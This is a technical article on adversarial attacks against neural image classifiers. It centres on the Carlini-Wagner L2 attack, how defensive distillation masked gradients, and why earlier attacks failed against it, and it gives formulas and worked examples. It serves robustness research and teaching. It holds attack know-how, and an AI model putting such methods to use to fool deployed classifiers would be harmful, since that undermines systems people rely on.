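# The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on neural network image classifiers and the defences it broke

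## Adversarial examples and the attacks known before 2016

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack is an algorithm that searches for the smallest change to an image that makes a neural network mislabel it. Carlini and Wagner introduced it in August 2016, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, along with two attacks that measure the size of the change differently. Their immediate aim was to test defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded on every image. According to Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, the L2 attack later defeated other defences, including MagNet, which tries to clean up incoming images, and various networks trained to detect tampering. Carlini and Wagner built the attack by taking a formulation from 2013 and repairing its weak points.

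### What a classifier computes

An image classifier is a function from pixels to labels. A grey image enters the network as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel; a colour image needs three numbers per pixel. The list passes through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and out of the last layer comes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, written $Z(x)$, and they can take any value. A function called softmax then turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, written $F(x)$ and usually read as probabilities:

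$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The predicted label, $C(x)$, is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and ship, and a photograph of a cat produces the logits 2, 1 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum, 10.48, gives the probabilities 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Training also requires a measure of how wrong this answer is, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The loss here is 0.35, but it would be 3.35 if the correct class were ship.

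The training algorithm computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights (the direction in which the loss increases fastest) and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. If a small change to the photograph, found this way, moves the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and −1, the probability of dog rises from 0.260 to 0.528, the cross-entropy for dog falls from 1.35 to 0.64, and the predicted label becomes dog. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to all three would leave them unchanged.

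### Adversarial examples, and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made hard-to-see changes to photographs of various objects until AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled them all "ostrich".

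That was a targeted attack, which must produce a particular wrong label chosen beforehand, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Older papers use other terms, such as "error-specific" and "error-generic" in *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends heavily on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report three figures for each attack. The average case uses a wrong label picked at random, the best case uses the wrong label that was easiest to reach, and the worst case uses the hardest. The best case amounts to an untargeted attack that is slow because it tries every wrong label.

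These attacks assume white-box access, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute exact gradients. Few real attackers have this access, but assuming it lets researchers test a defence against the worst case. Attackers without it can train a substitute network and attack that instead, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer by training networks on two separate halves of a set of handwritten digits. Examples made on a network from the first half fooled a network of the same architecture from the second half only 5.9% of the time. When the researchers enlarged the changes by about 40% on average, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

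Researchers commonly use three distances to measure how much an image has changed. Let $\delta$ be the change, with one entry per pixel value. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that changed. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single entry. Two changes can be nearly the same size by one measure and very different by the others. On an image of 28 by 28 pixels, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of 1.4, an L-infinity distance of 0.05 and an L0 distance of 784. Turning two black pixels white also gives an L2 distance of about 1.4, but an L-infinity distance of 1 and an L0 distance of 2. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three matches human perception perfectly. From here on, "distortion" means L2 distance with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, unless another measure is named.

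Three datasets recur in the experiments:

- MNIST: grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10: small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as ships and dogs.
- ImageNet: larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The search, and what a failed search proves

Szegedy and colleagues also wrote down the problem that later attacks try to solve. Given an image $x$ with $n$ pixel values and a target label $t$, find the change $\delta$ that solves

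$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t \quad \text{and} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The last condition, the box constraint, requires every pixel to stay between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid image. For an untargeted attack, the middle condition becomes $C(x+\delta) \neq C(x)$.

The middle condition is hard to optimise directly. The label changes abruptly, for example from cat to dog, so it has no useful gradient. The scores that determine the label are a non-convex function of the pixels, so gradient descent can get stuck in one of many local minima. Practical attacks therefore solve an easier problem. Some are still minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that works. Others are fixed-budget attacks, which set a maximum size for the change and look for any that works within it.

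An attack gives only an upper bound on $d^*$, the true distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. If it finds an adversarial example at distance 2, then $d^*$ is at most 2 but could still be 0.2. Finding none proves nothing about $d^*$, because the search may have missed one. Showing that no adversarial example exists within some distance takes a mathematical argument covering every image in that region, and Carlini and Wagner noted in 2016 that all attempts so far had needed approximations.

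A defence may move adversarial examples further from the original images, or it may only make them harder for the attack to find. In both cases the attack's success rate falls and the measured distortion rises. These results depend on the attack as well as the network, and a weaker attack makes the network appear more robust.

### Gradient descent against malware detectors

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) described an early attack of this kind in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013 and posted openly four years later. They studied security software, where a classifier labels files as malicious or legitimate. The classifier computes a score $g(x)$, and a negative score means legitimate. The attack lowers a malicious file's score by gradient descent, and whenever the sample strays beyond a maximum distance $d_{\max}$ from the original,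 it projects the sample back onto that limit. It seeks the lowest score within that distance, rather than just a negative one, because a defender could stop a borderline sample by shifting the threshold a little.

Biggio and colleagues tried their gradient-descent attack on a handwritten 3, aiming to have it classified as a 7, and then on a set of 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, described by how often certain keywords occur in them. Since deleting parts of a PDF tends to break it, the attack could only add keywords. Five to ten additions got malicious files past a linear classifier almost every time. Neural networks seemed "much more robust" because their scores are nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the descent stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attack that pulled the sample towards regions full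 of legitimate files. This let the search cross the flat regions and evade the same networks.

### The L-BFGS search

Szegedy and colleagues were after something else, namely whether networks that generalise well are also stable under tiny changes. They replaced the constrained problem with a single sum to minimise,

$$c\,\|\delta\| + \text{loss}(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

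where the loss is typically the cross-entropy for the target label. The first term keeps the change small and the second pulls towards the wrong label. The weight $c$ sets the balance between them, and since nobody knows the right value in advance, the attack solves the problem repeatedly for different values, looking for the one that gives the closest adversarial example. (In the Carlini-Wagner attack the constant sits on the other term, so there a large $c$ favours misclassification.) For the minimisation they used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients, in a version that handles box constraints natively. With a convex loss the procedure would give the exact answer. Networks are not convex, so it gives an approximation.

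The attack reduced one small MNIST network's accuracy on the training images to zero with a root-mean-square change of 0.058 per pixel, equal to an L2 distortion of about 1.6. The same network made no errors when random noise of 0.1 per pixel was added, so it was fragile only in particular directions that random sampling almost never hits. The attack was also slow. In a later comparison, it took over four seconds per image on MNIST and over fifty on one CIFAR-10 network.

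### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wanted adversarial examples cheap enough to train on, and they had a theory of why cheap ones should exist. Take a purely linear score, a weighted sum of $n$ pixels. Move each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight. If the weights have average size $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $m = 0.05$ and 784 pixels that comes to 3.9, although no pixel has moved by more than a tenth of its range. The effect grows with the number of pixels while the L-infinity distance stays put. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, and the method is that trick in one line:

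$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}(x, y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, so the step raises the loss on the right answer. The method computes one gradient, takes one step, and clips the pixels to the valid range. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, it produced an error rate of 99.9% on a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% on a deeper "maxout" network. Training on such examples reduced the maxout network's error rate on them to 17.9%. The method is a crude way to measure distance, though, because it tries only one direction and moves every pixel by the same amount. A later iterative version, which Wiyatno and colleagues call the basic iterative method, takes many small steps and clips the total change to $\epsilon$.

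### The Jacobian saliency map attack

In some inputs, such as malware files, an attacker can change only a few features. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, therefore built JSMA, an L0 attack, meaning that it alters as few pixels as possible. It computes the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel, and uses it to score pairs of pixels. For each pair, let $\alpha$ be the combined effect on the target class and $\beta$ the combined effect on all other classes. The attack picks the pair with $\alpha > 0$, $\beta < 0$ and the largest product $-\alpha\beta$, sets both pixels to full intensity, and repeats the process.

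Two pixels can meet both conditions together when neither does alone. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has effects of 5 on the target and 0.1 on the rest, so it fails the second condition, and another has −0.5 and −6, so it fails the first. Their combined effects are 4.5 and −5.9, which meet both. On MNIST the attack produced the chosen label 97.1% of the time, and successful attacks changed 4% of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784. An ImageNet-sized image has so many pairs that Carlini and Wagner estimated the work at $2^{36}$ operations per step and could not run the attack there.

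One detail mattered later. Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives before the softmax, because the softmax made them swing to extreme values.

### DeepFool and the problem of the ruler

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an untargeted minimum-norm attack to measure robustness accurately. For a linear two-class score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the shortest move to the boundary is exactly $-f(x)\,w / \|w\|_2^2$. If $w = (3, 4)$ and $f(x) = 1$, the move is $(-0.12, -0.16)$, which has length 0.2. With more classes, DeepFool computes this distance for each rival class and moves towards the nearest boundary. Real networks are not linear, so the attack treats the network as linear around the current image, takes the step, and repeats from the new position until the label changes. This usually takes fewer than three rounds. The attack lengthens the final perturbation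 by 2% to carry the image across the boundary. The method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then ran three attacks on the same networks. The figures below are average distortions divided by the image's L2 length, so each row gives three estimates of the same quantity.

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
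| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | not reported | 0.047 |

The last column makes the MNIST network look five times as robust as DeepFool shows it to be, and the ImageNet network about 25 times. The comparison slightly disadvantages the fast gradient sign method, because it used one $\epsilon$ for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them. But people did use the method to measure robustness, and it could also give a wrong picture of how robustness changed. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 network on fast gradient sign examples, measurements with the same method overstated the benefit and did not show an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

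DeepFool also overestimated the distortion needed to fool a network. Carlini and Wagner reimplemented it and compared it with the best case of their L2 attack on undefended networks. On their MNIST network, the average distortion was 2.11 for DeepFool and 1.36 for the new attack; on CIFAR-10, it was 0.85 and 0.17. DeepFool found no adversarial examples on distilled networks, because the gradients it needed had almost vanished.

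## Defensive distillation, 2015 to July 2016

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed the defence used in the distilled networks that defeated DeepFool. Distillation began as a compression method, in which a small network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used the procedure to make the second one harder to attack.

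### The four steps

The defence relies on a version of softmax with an extra parameter $T$, the temperature:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

Ordinary networks use $T = 1$. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their order. At $T = 100$, the cat photograph's probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035 become 0.338, 0.334 and 0.328. To distil a network defensively, the defender takes four steps:

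1. Train a network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature $T$, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run this network on the training images, still at $T$, and record its probabilities for each image. These are the soft labels. An untidy 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the same images, again at $T$, using the soft labels in place of the ordinary ones.
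4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

The cost is one extra training run, and the finished classifier is no slower than before.

Papernot and colleagues expected this to help partly because soft labels carry more information than ordinary ones. An ordinary label identifies the untidy 7 only as a 7, which pushes the network towards overconfidence. A soft label also records that the digit resembles a 1, so a network trained on soft labels should overfit less, and its outputs should change more smoothly between training images.

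They also had an argument about sensitivity. The derivative of a probability with respect to pixel $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T}\,F_i\left(\frac{\partial Z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l F_l\,\frac{\partial Z_l}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

For fixed logits, raising $T$ therefore shrinks every derivative. The factor $1/T$ disappears in step 4, but Papernot and colleagues expected the lower sensitivity to remain "encoded in the weights". They described this as an intuition that needed further analysis. Its weak point is that it assumes fixed logits, when training at a different temperature changes them.

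### The 2015 results

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with JSMA, their own attack. For each dataset they took 100 test images and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine wrong classes, counting an attempt as a failure if it needed to change more than 112 pixel values. The table gives the share of the 900 attempts that succeeded.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
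|---|---|---|
| Not distilled | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distilled at T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distilled at T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distilled at T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distilled at T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy hardly suffered. At $T = 20$ it fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

The row for $T = 1$ is evidence against the argument about labels, because those networks also trained on soft labels and were almost as easy to attack as the undistilled ones, or slightly easier. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) later trained a single network at a high temperature without soft labels and ran it at $T = 1$. It was as accurate and as resistant as a distilled network, so the protection came from the temperature.

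Distillation also shrank the gradients that JSMA follows. Papernot and colleagues measured the mean gradient size for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It was below $10^{-40}$ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 images with distillation at $T = 100$. They reported a reduction by a factor of more than $10^{30}$ and took it as a sign that the network had become smoother. But their software used 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about $10^{-38}$ and cannot represent anything much below $10^{-45}$, so gradients this small suggest a numerical problem at least as much as a smooth function.

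They also averaged the network's confidence over the CIFAR-10 test set, counting each misclassified image as zero, and got 81.06% at $T = 20$. Since the network classified only 81.39% of the images correctly, its confidence on those must have averaged more than 99%, even though distillation was meant to curb overconfidence.

For the easiest target for each image, the average share of pixel values that JSMA had to change rose from 1.55% to 14.08% on MNIST and from 0.39% to 2.57% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues used this share as their measure of robustness, though it is only an upper bound. The MNIST figure equals 110 pixels, just under the limit of 112, so it may largely reflect failed searches.

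Papernot et al. (2015) acknowledged that L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method might still work against defensive distillation, and wrote that it was "not clear" how an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt to it. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), a short note dated 19 July, tested the fast gradient sign method. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the attack fooled an undistilled MNIST network on 88.03% of the 10,000 test images, but its success rate was below 1.5% on a network distilled at temperature $T = 100$.

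### Why the gradients vanish

During training at $T = 100$, the softmax divides every logit by 100. Training still pushes the probability of the correct class toward 1, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016) checked this on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The sum of the absolute values of the ten logits averaged 5.8 on the undistilled network and 482 on the distilled one. The logits stay this large when the temperature is set back to 1 and the softmax no longer divides them by 100.

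Suppose an ordinary two-class network gives the correct class a logit 5 higher than the other. The other class then has a probability of about 0.0067. To reach the same probability at $T = 100$, a network needs a gap of 500. At $T = 1$ that gap makes the other class's probability

$$\frac{e^{-500}}{1 + e^{-500}} \approx 10^{-217}$$

which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. A much smaller gap would have been enough. The correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once the gap passes about 17, and the other class's rounds to exactly 0 a little past 100.

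These roundings remove the gradient. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial Z_i} = F_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the class named in the loss and 0 for the others. If the loss names the correct class, the derivative is $1 - 1 = 0$ for that class and $0 - 0 = 0$ for the rest. The pixel gradients are sums of these values multiplied by other derivatives, so they are zero as well. Nearby adversarial examples may still exist, but the attack has no direction to follow.

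The same effect can still be mistaken for robustness. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 at $T = 100$, then ran and attacked it at $T = 1$. It kept 94.29% accuracy under projected gradient descent, a fixed-budget attack that takes many small gradient steps, whereas a network trained at $T = 1$ kept none. They called the benefit surprising and argued that the attack's gradients were intact because it ran at $T = 1$, but that is the setting in which inflated logits disrupt the gradients. Under a Carlini-Wagner attack with the same limit on the change, the network's accuracy was 37.32%, compared with 19.19% for the one trained at $T = 1$. There may be a modest real gain, but at least 57 of the 94 points arose because the weaker attack failed.

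### How each attack fails

**L-BFGS.** This attack minimises the cross-entropy for a target label. In their August paper, Carlini and Wagner reported that the gradient rounded to zero on distilled networks, so the optimiser stopped without making progress. Their remedy was to divide the logits by the training temperature before the softmax:

$$F'(x) = \text{softmax}(Z(x)/T)$$

Dividing the logits by 100 reduces the gap from 500 back to 5, which returns the other class's probability to 0.0067 and gives L-BFGS a gradient it can use. The division does not change which logit is highest, so an adversarial example for the rescaled network also fools the original.

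It is less clear that L-BFGS had to fail. When the loss names a target class, $y_t$ is 1 and $F_t$ is 0, so the derivative for the target's logit is −1, the largest magnitude the formula allows. Katzir and Elovici made this point and fooled a distilled two-digit classifier with a simple targeted version of the fast gradient sign method. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, had already found that the targeted method worked on distilled networks for three full datasets. L-BFGS probably failed because of how the loss was coded. A program that calculates $F_t$ first gets zero and can't differentiate its logarithm, but one that calculates the log-probability directly from the logits still gets a derivative of −1.

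When they tested distillation, Papernot and colleagues switched JSMA from derivatives of the logits to derivatives of the probabilities. The derivative of $F_i$ with respect to its own logit is $F_i(1 - F_i)$, and with respect to another logit it is $-F_i F_j$. If one probability is 1 and the others are 0, all of these products are zero. There is no logarithm to cancel the tiny factor, so choosing a target does not help. The attack finds no pixels that raise the target's probability, and stops.

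The version of JSMA that uses logits has no vanishing gradients. Carlini and Wagner attributed the attack's failure to its treating all changes in the logits as equally important, although their effects on the probabilities differ enormously. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class's probability at practically zero, while lowering the highest logit from 10 to 0 can change the label. If a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, the attack rejects it, even though the least likely class has no chance of becoming the predicted label.

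Carlini and Wagner argued that distillation magnifies this flaw by enlarging the logits, but that cannot be the full explanation. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes neither the signs of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ nor the ranking of pixel pairs, so the attack would make the same choices. The distilled network's logits for unlikely classes must also respond differently to changes in the pixels, which Carlini and Wagner did not measure.

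The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each derivative, so a gradient of $10^{-30}$ works as well as a gradient of 1, but a gradient of exactly zero leaves the image unchanged. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the "adversarial" images it produced for distilled MNIST networks were usually identical to the originals. When they used changes calculated on another model, the distilled networks no longer appeared robust.

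Dividing the logits by $T$ should therefore have revived this attack too. Carlini and Wagner reported that it did not, and wrote, "We are unable to explain this phenomenon." They cited Papernot and McDaniel's July note for the result, but the note describes only the ordinary attack. Katzir and Elovici's analysis explains why the untargeted method fails before the division but not why it would fail afterwards.

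Later work suggests that the result was more likely a peculiarity of that experiment than a general rule. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a different CIFAR-10 network whose gradient entries were almost all zero. Dividing its logits by a constant made projected gradient descent much more effective, even though the attack was untargeted. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) choose the constant from the gap between the two highest logits, so an attacker doesn't need to know the training temperature.

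### The first break

Carlini and Wagner published their first attack on defensive distillation in July 2016, a month before the L2 attack. It was a modified JSMA. They took derivatives of the probabilities, as Papernot and colleagues had, but divided the logits by $T$ first. They also replaced the product $-\alpha\beta$ with the difference $\alpha - \beta$ and searched over single pixels instead of pairs. At each step the attack changes the pixel $p$ that maximises

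$$2\,\frac{\partial F'(x)_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_j \frac{\partial F'(x)_j}{\partial x_p}$$

Probabilities always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0 and the formula's second term disappears. The attack therefore picks the pixel that raises the target's probability most. It doesn't need to pick pixels in pairs, because raising the target's probability always lowers the combined probability of the other classes, leaving nothing for a second pixel to offset.

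Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on an MNIST network distilled at $T = 100$, the temperature at which the original attack had succeeded 0.45% of the time. With the same limit of 112 changed pixels, the attack produced the chosen label on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, which they reported as 4.7% of the image. The attack also worked at the other temperatures they tried between 1 and 100.

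On an undistilled network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner warned that the comparison was not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. Still, they found no sign that distillation had made the network more secure. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and proposed a revised version.

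The modified JSMA broke distillation but was a poor measure of robustness. It chose pixels greedily, never reversed a choice, and missed 14% of its targets on an undefended network.

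## August 2016: a loss on the logits and a search for the trade-off

Unlike the modified JSMA, the L2 attack adjusts every pixel at each of its thousands of steps, and later steps can undo earlier ones. Carlini and Wagner kept the outline of the L-BFGS search but compared several loss functions and ways of handling the box constraint.

### From a condition to a penalty

Since gradient descent cannot use the condition $C(x+\delta) = t$ directly, Carlini and Wagner replace it with a function $f$ that is at most zero exactly when the network outputs the target label:

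$$f(x+\delta) \le 0 \iff C(x+\delta) = t$$

They then add $f$ to the quantity they minimise:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

This is a penalty method. An image that misses the target label is still allowed, but it adds a penalty to the total, weighted by the trade-off constant $c$. Squaring the distortion gives that term a simple gradient, $2\delta$, which exists everywhere. The gradient of the unsquared distance does not exist at $\delta = 0$, where the search starts. A change of variables based on the tanh function enforces the box constraint.

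The cat photograph has logits 2, 1 and −1, and the target is dog, whose logit is 1. One candidate for $f$ is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, with any negative result replaced by zero. Here $f$ is 2 − 1 = 1. If the logits change to 1.4, 1.6 and −1, the difference is −0.2, so $f$ is 0 and the attack has succeeded.

### Seven candidates for f

Carlini and Wagner compared seven functions. In the table, $m_Z$ is the difference just described, $\max_{i\neq t} Z_i - Z_t$, and $m_F$ is the same difference between probabilities. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^u)$, is a smooth version of $\max(u, 0)$. The table gives the formulas as they printed them, with the average distortion and success rate on 1,000 MNIST instances using the change of variables. The three results columns show the best, average and worst cases.

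| | Formula as printed | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $-\text{loss}(x', t) + 1$ | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| $f_2$ | $\max(m_F, 0)$ | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| $f_3$ | $\text{softplus}(m_F) - \ln 2$ | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| $f_4$ | $\max(0.5 - F_t, 0)$ | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| $f_5$ | $-\ln(2F_t - 2)$ | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
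| $f_6$ | $\max(m_Z, 0)$ | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| $f_7$ | $\text{softplus}(m_Z) - \ln 2$ | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The averages cover only successful attacks. $f_2$ therefore seems to need less distortion as the target gets harder, because at 18% success only the easy images are left in the average.

The table's caption calls the figures L2 distortions, but they are probably squared distances. The square roots for $f_6$ are 1.39, 1.86 and 2.46, close to the 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 that Carlini and Wagner report for the finished attack. Carlini (2016) also uses the name "l2dist" for the squared distance in *l2_attack.py*, the program for the L2 attack. If the figures are squared, the gaps between the candidates are smaller than they look, and the "factor of three" that Carlini and Wagner see between the best and worst functions would be well under two in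 distance.

Two of the formulas cannot be right. The cross-entropy for dog on the unaltered cat photograph is 1.35, so $f_1$ equals −0.35, which should mean that the attack has already succeeded. Minimising it would make dog even less likely. And $f_5$ takes the logarithm of $2F_t - 2$, which is never positive because a probability cannot exceed 1. The likely cause is a change of notation. Carlini and Wagner wrote an earlier version of the list for untargeted attacks, with the correct class's probability $F_s$ in place of the target's, and there $f_5$ is $-\ln(2 - 2F_s)$, a sensible function. Its targeted counterpart is $-\ln(2F_t)$, which falls to zero when the target's probability reaches one half. (That is a little stricter than necessary, since a class can win with less than half. The same goes for $f_4$.)

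The repaired function, $-\ln(2F_t)$, is the cross-entropy for the target minus a constant, and flipping the sign of $f_1$ gives the same cross-entropy plus a constant. Constants don't affect the gradient, so the two rows should be identical, but they differ. The printed formulas don't show which function produced the $f_1$ row.

In Carlini and Wagner's table, cross-entropy was the worst only among the functions that always succeeded, although they call it the worst performer. The functions $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ failed on at least three quarters of the hardest targets. If $f_5$ was $-\ln(2F_t)$, cross-entropy also came within a few per cent of the winner. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against using differences between probabilities, but rather weak evidence against cross-entropy on an ordinary network.

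They chose $f_6$. The finished attack uses it in a slightly more general form, the margin loss:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

All the results below use a confidence parameter $\kappa$ of zero, which makes the loss exactly $f_6$. With a larger $\kappa$, the loss reaches its minimum only when the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least $\kappa$.

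### Why the logits work better than the probabilities

Carlini and Wagner explain the result through the size of the gradient. Suppose for a moment that the first term is the plain distance, not its square. A small step of length $\epsilon$ away from the image adds $\epsilon$ to the distance and removes up to $c\,\|\nabla f\|\,\epsilon$ from the penalty. The step pays off only if

$$c > \frac{1}{\|\nabla f\|}$$

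The useful value of $c$ is therefore about one over the size of the gradient. A single value works for the whole search only if the gradient stays roughly the same size from the original image to the adversarial example.

Carlini and Wagner built adversarial examples for the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, moved in a straight line from each original to its adversarial example, and recorded the target class's logit along the way. The logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability must therefore follow an S-shaped logistic curve, which is nearly flat at the start. They measured an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of about 500,000.

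A two-class network reproduces these figures if the other class starts 14.5 logits ahead of the target and its lead shrinks by 2 for every unit of distance. The target's probability, $F_t$, starts at about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and its gradient, $2F_t(1-F_t)$, starts at about $10^{-6}$, or $2^{-20}$. At the boundary between the classes, $F_t$ is 0.5 and its gradient is 0.5, or $2^{-1}$. The gradient of the logit difference has size 2 at both points.

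The problem remains with the squared distance. Its gradient, $2\delta$, is zero at the original image, so any positive $c$ produces some movement. But with $f_4$ in this example, the descent stalls within half a unit of the image unless $c$ exceeds about 365,000, and the boundary is 7.25 units away. Close to the boundary, a $c$ of 29 would be enough. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore thousands of times too large to finish it well, because the distortion term has little effect by then. Carlini and Wagner found the same thing in practice. When they tried constants from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, the average for $f_4$ was $10^6$.

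They also apply this argument to $f_1$, but it fails there because the targeted cross-entropy has a large gradient at the original image, just as it does on distilled networks. The earlier version of the paper makes the better objection that cross-entropy keeps rewarding movement after the label has changed. For an untargeted attack, which lowers the correct class's log-probability, this reward has no limit. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, add that the untargeted loss starts close to zero on a confident network and grows by several orders of magnitude during the search. The gradient also grows, which makes it hard to pick a step size.

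The margin loss has another advantage, which does not show up on an ordinary MNIST network. Its gradient never passes through the softmax, so it cannot vanish there. If training makes every logit 100 times larger, the margin loss and its gradient grow by the same factor, and dividing $c$ by 100 restores the original problem exactly. In their published code, *nn robust attacks*, Carlini and Wagner therefore ask users to supply the network without its softmax.

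### Choosing c

It helps to solve a case exactly. Let the margin at the original image be 4, and let its gradient have size 2 everywhere. Moving a distance $r$ straight towards the boundary reduces the margin to $4 - 2r$, so the smallest successful distortion is 2. The attack minimises

$$r^2 + c\,\max(4 - 2r,\ 0)$$

Before the boundary, the derivative of the total is $2r - 2c$, which is zero at $r = c$. If $c$ is 1, the minimum is at $r = 1$, where the margin is still 2, so the attack fails. Every $c$ below 2 fails in the same way. If $c$ is 2 or more, the total falls until $r = 2$. Beyond that point the penalty is zero and the distortion only grows, so the minimum stays at $r = 2$ however large $c$ is.

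A penalty that gives the exact answer at a finite weight is known as an exact penalty. It owes this property to the sharp corner at zero. Squaring the margin would round off the corner, and so does cross-entropy, which for two classes equals the softplus of the margin. The distances at which the three versions settle in this example are:

| $c$ | Margin loss | Squared margin | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
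| 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 2.54 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.00 (just short) | 3.64 |

With the squared margin as its loss, the attack approaches the boundary but never reaches it, while with cross-entropy it reaches the boundary at one value of $c$ and overshoots at larger values. A careful enough search will find that value, which may be why $f_5$ and $f_7$ did almost as well as $f_6$ when Carlini and Wagner searched for $c$ over 20 rounds for each function. With fewer rounds, the margin loss $f_6$ should have a larger advantage.

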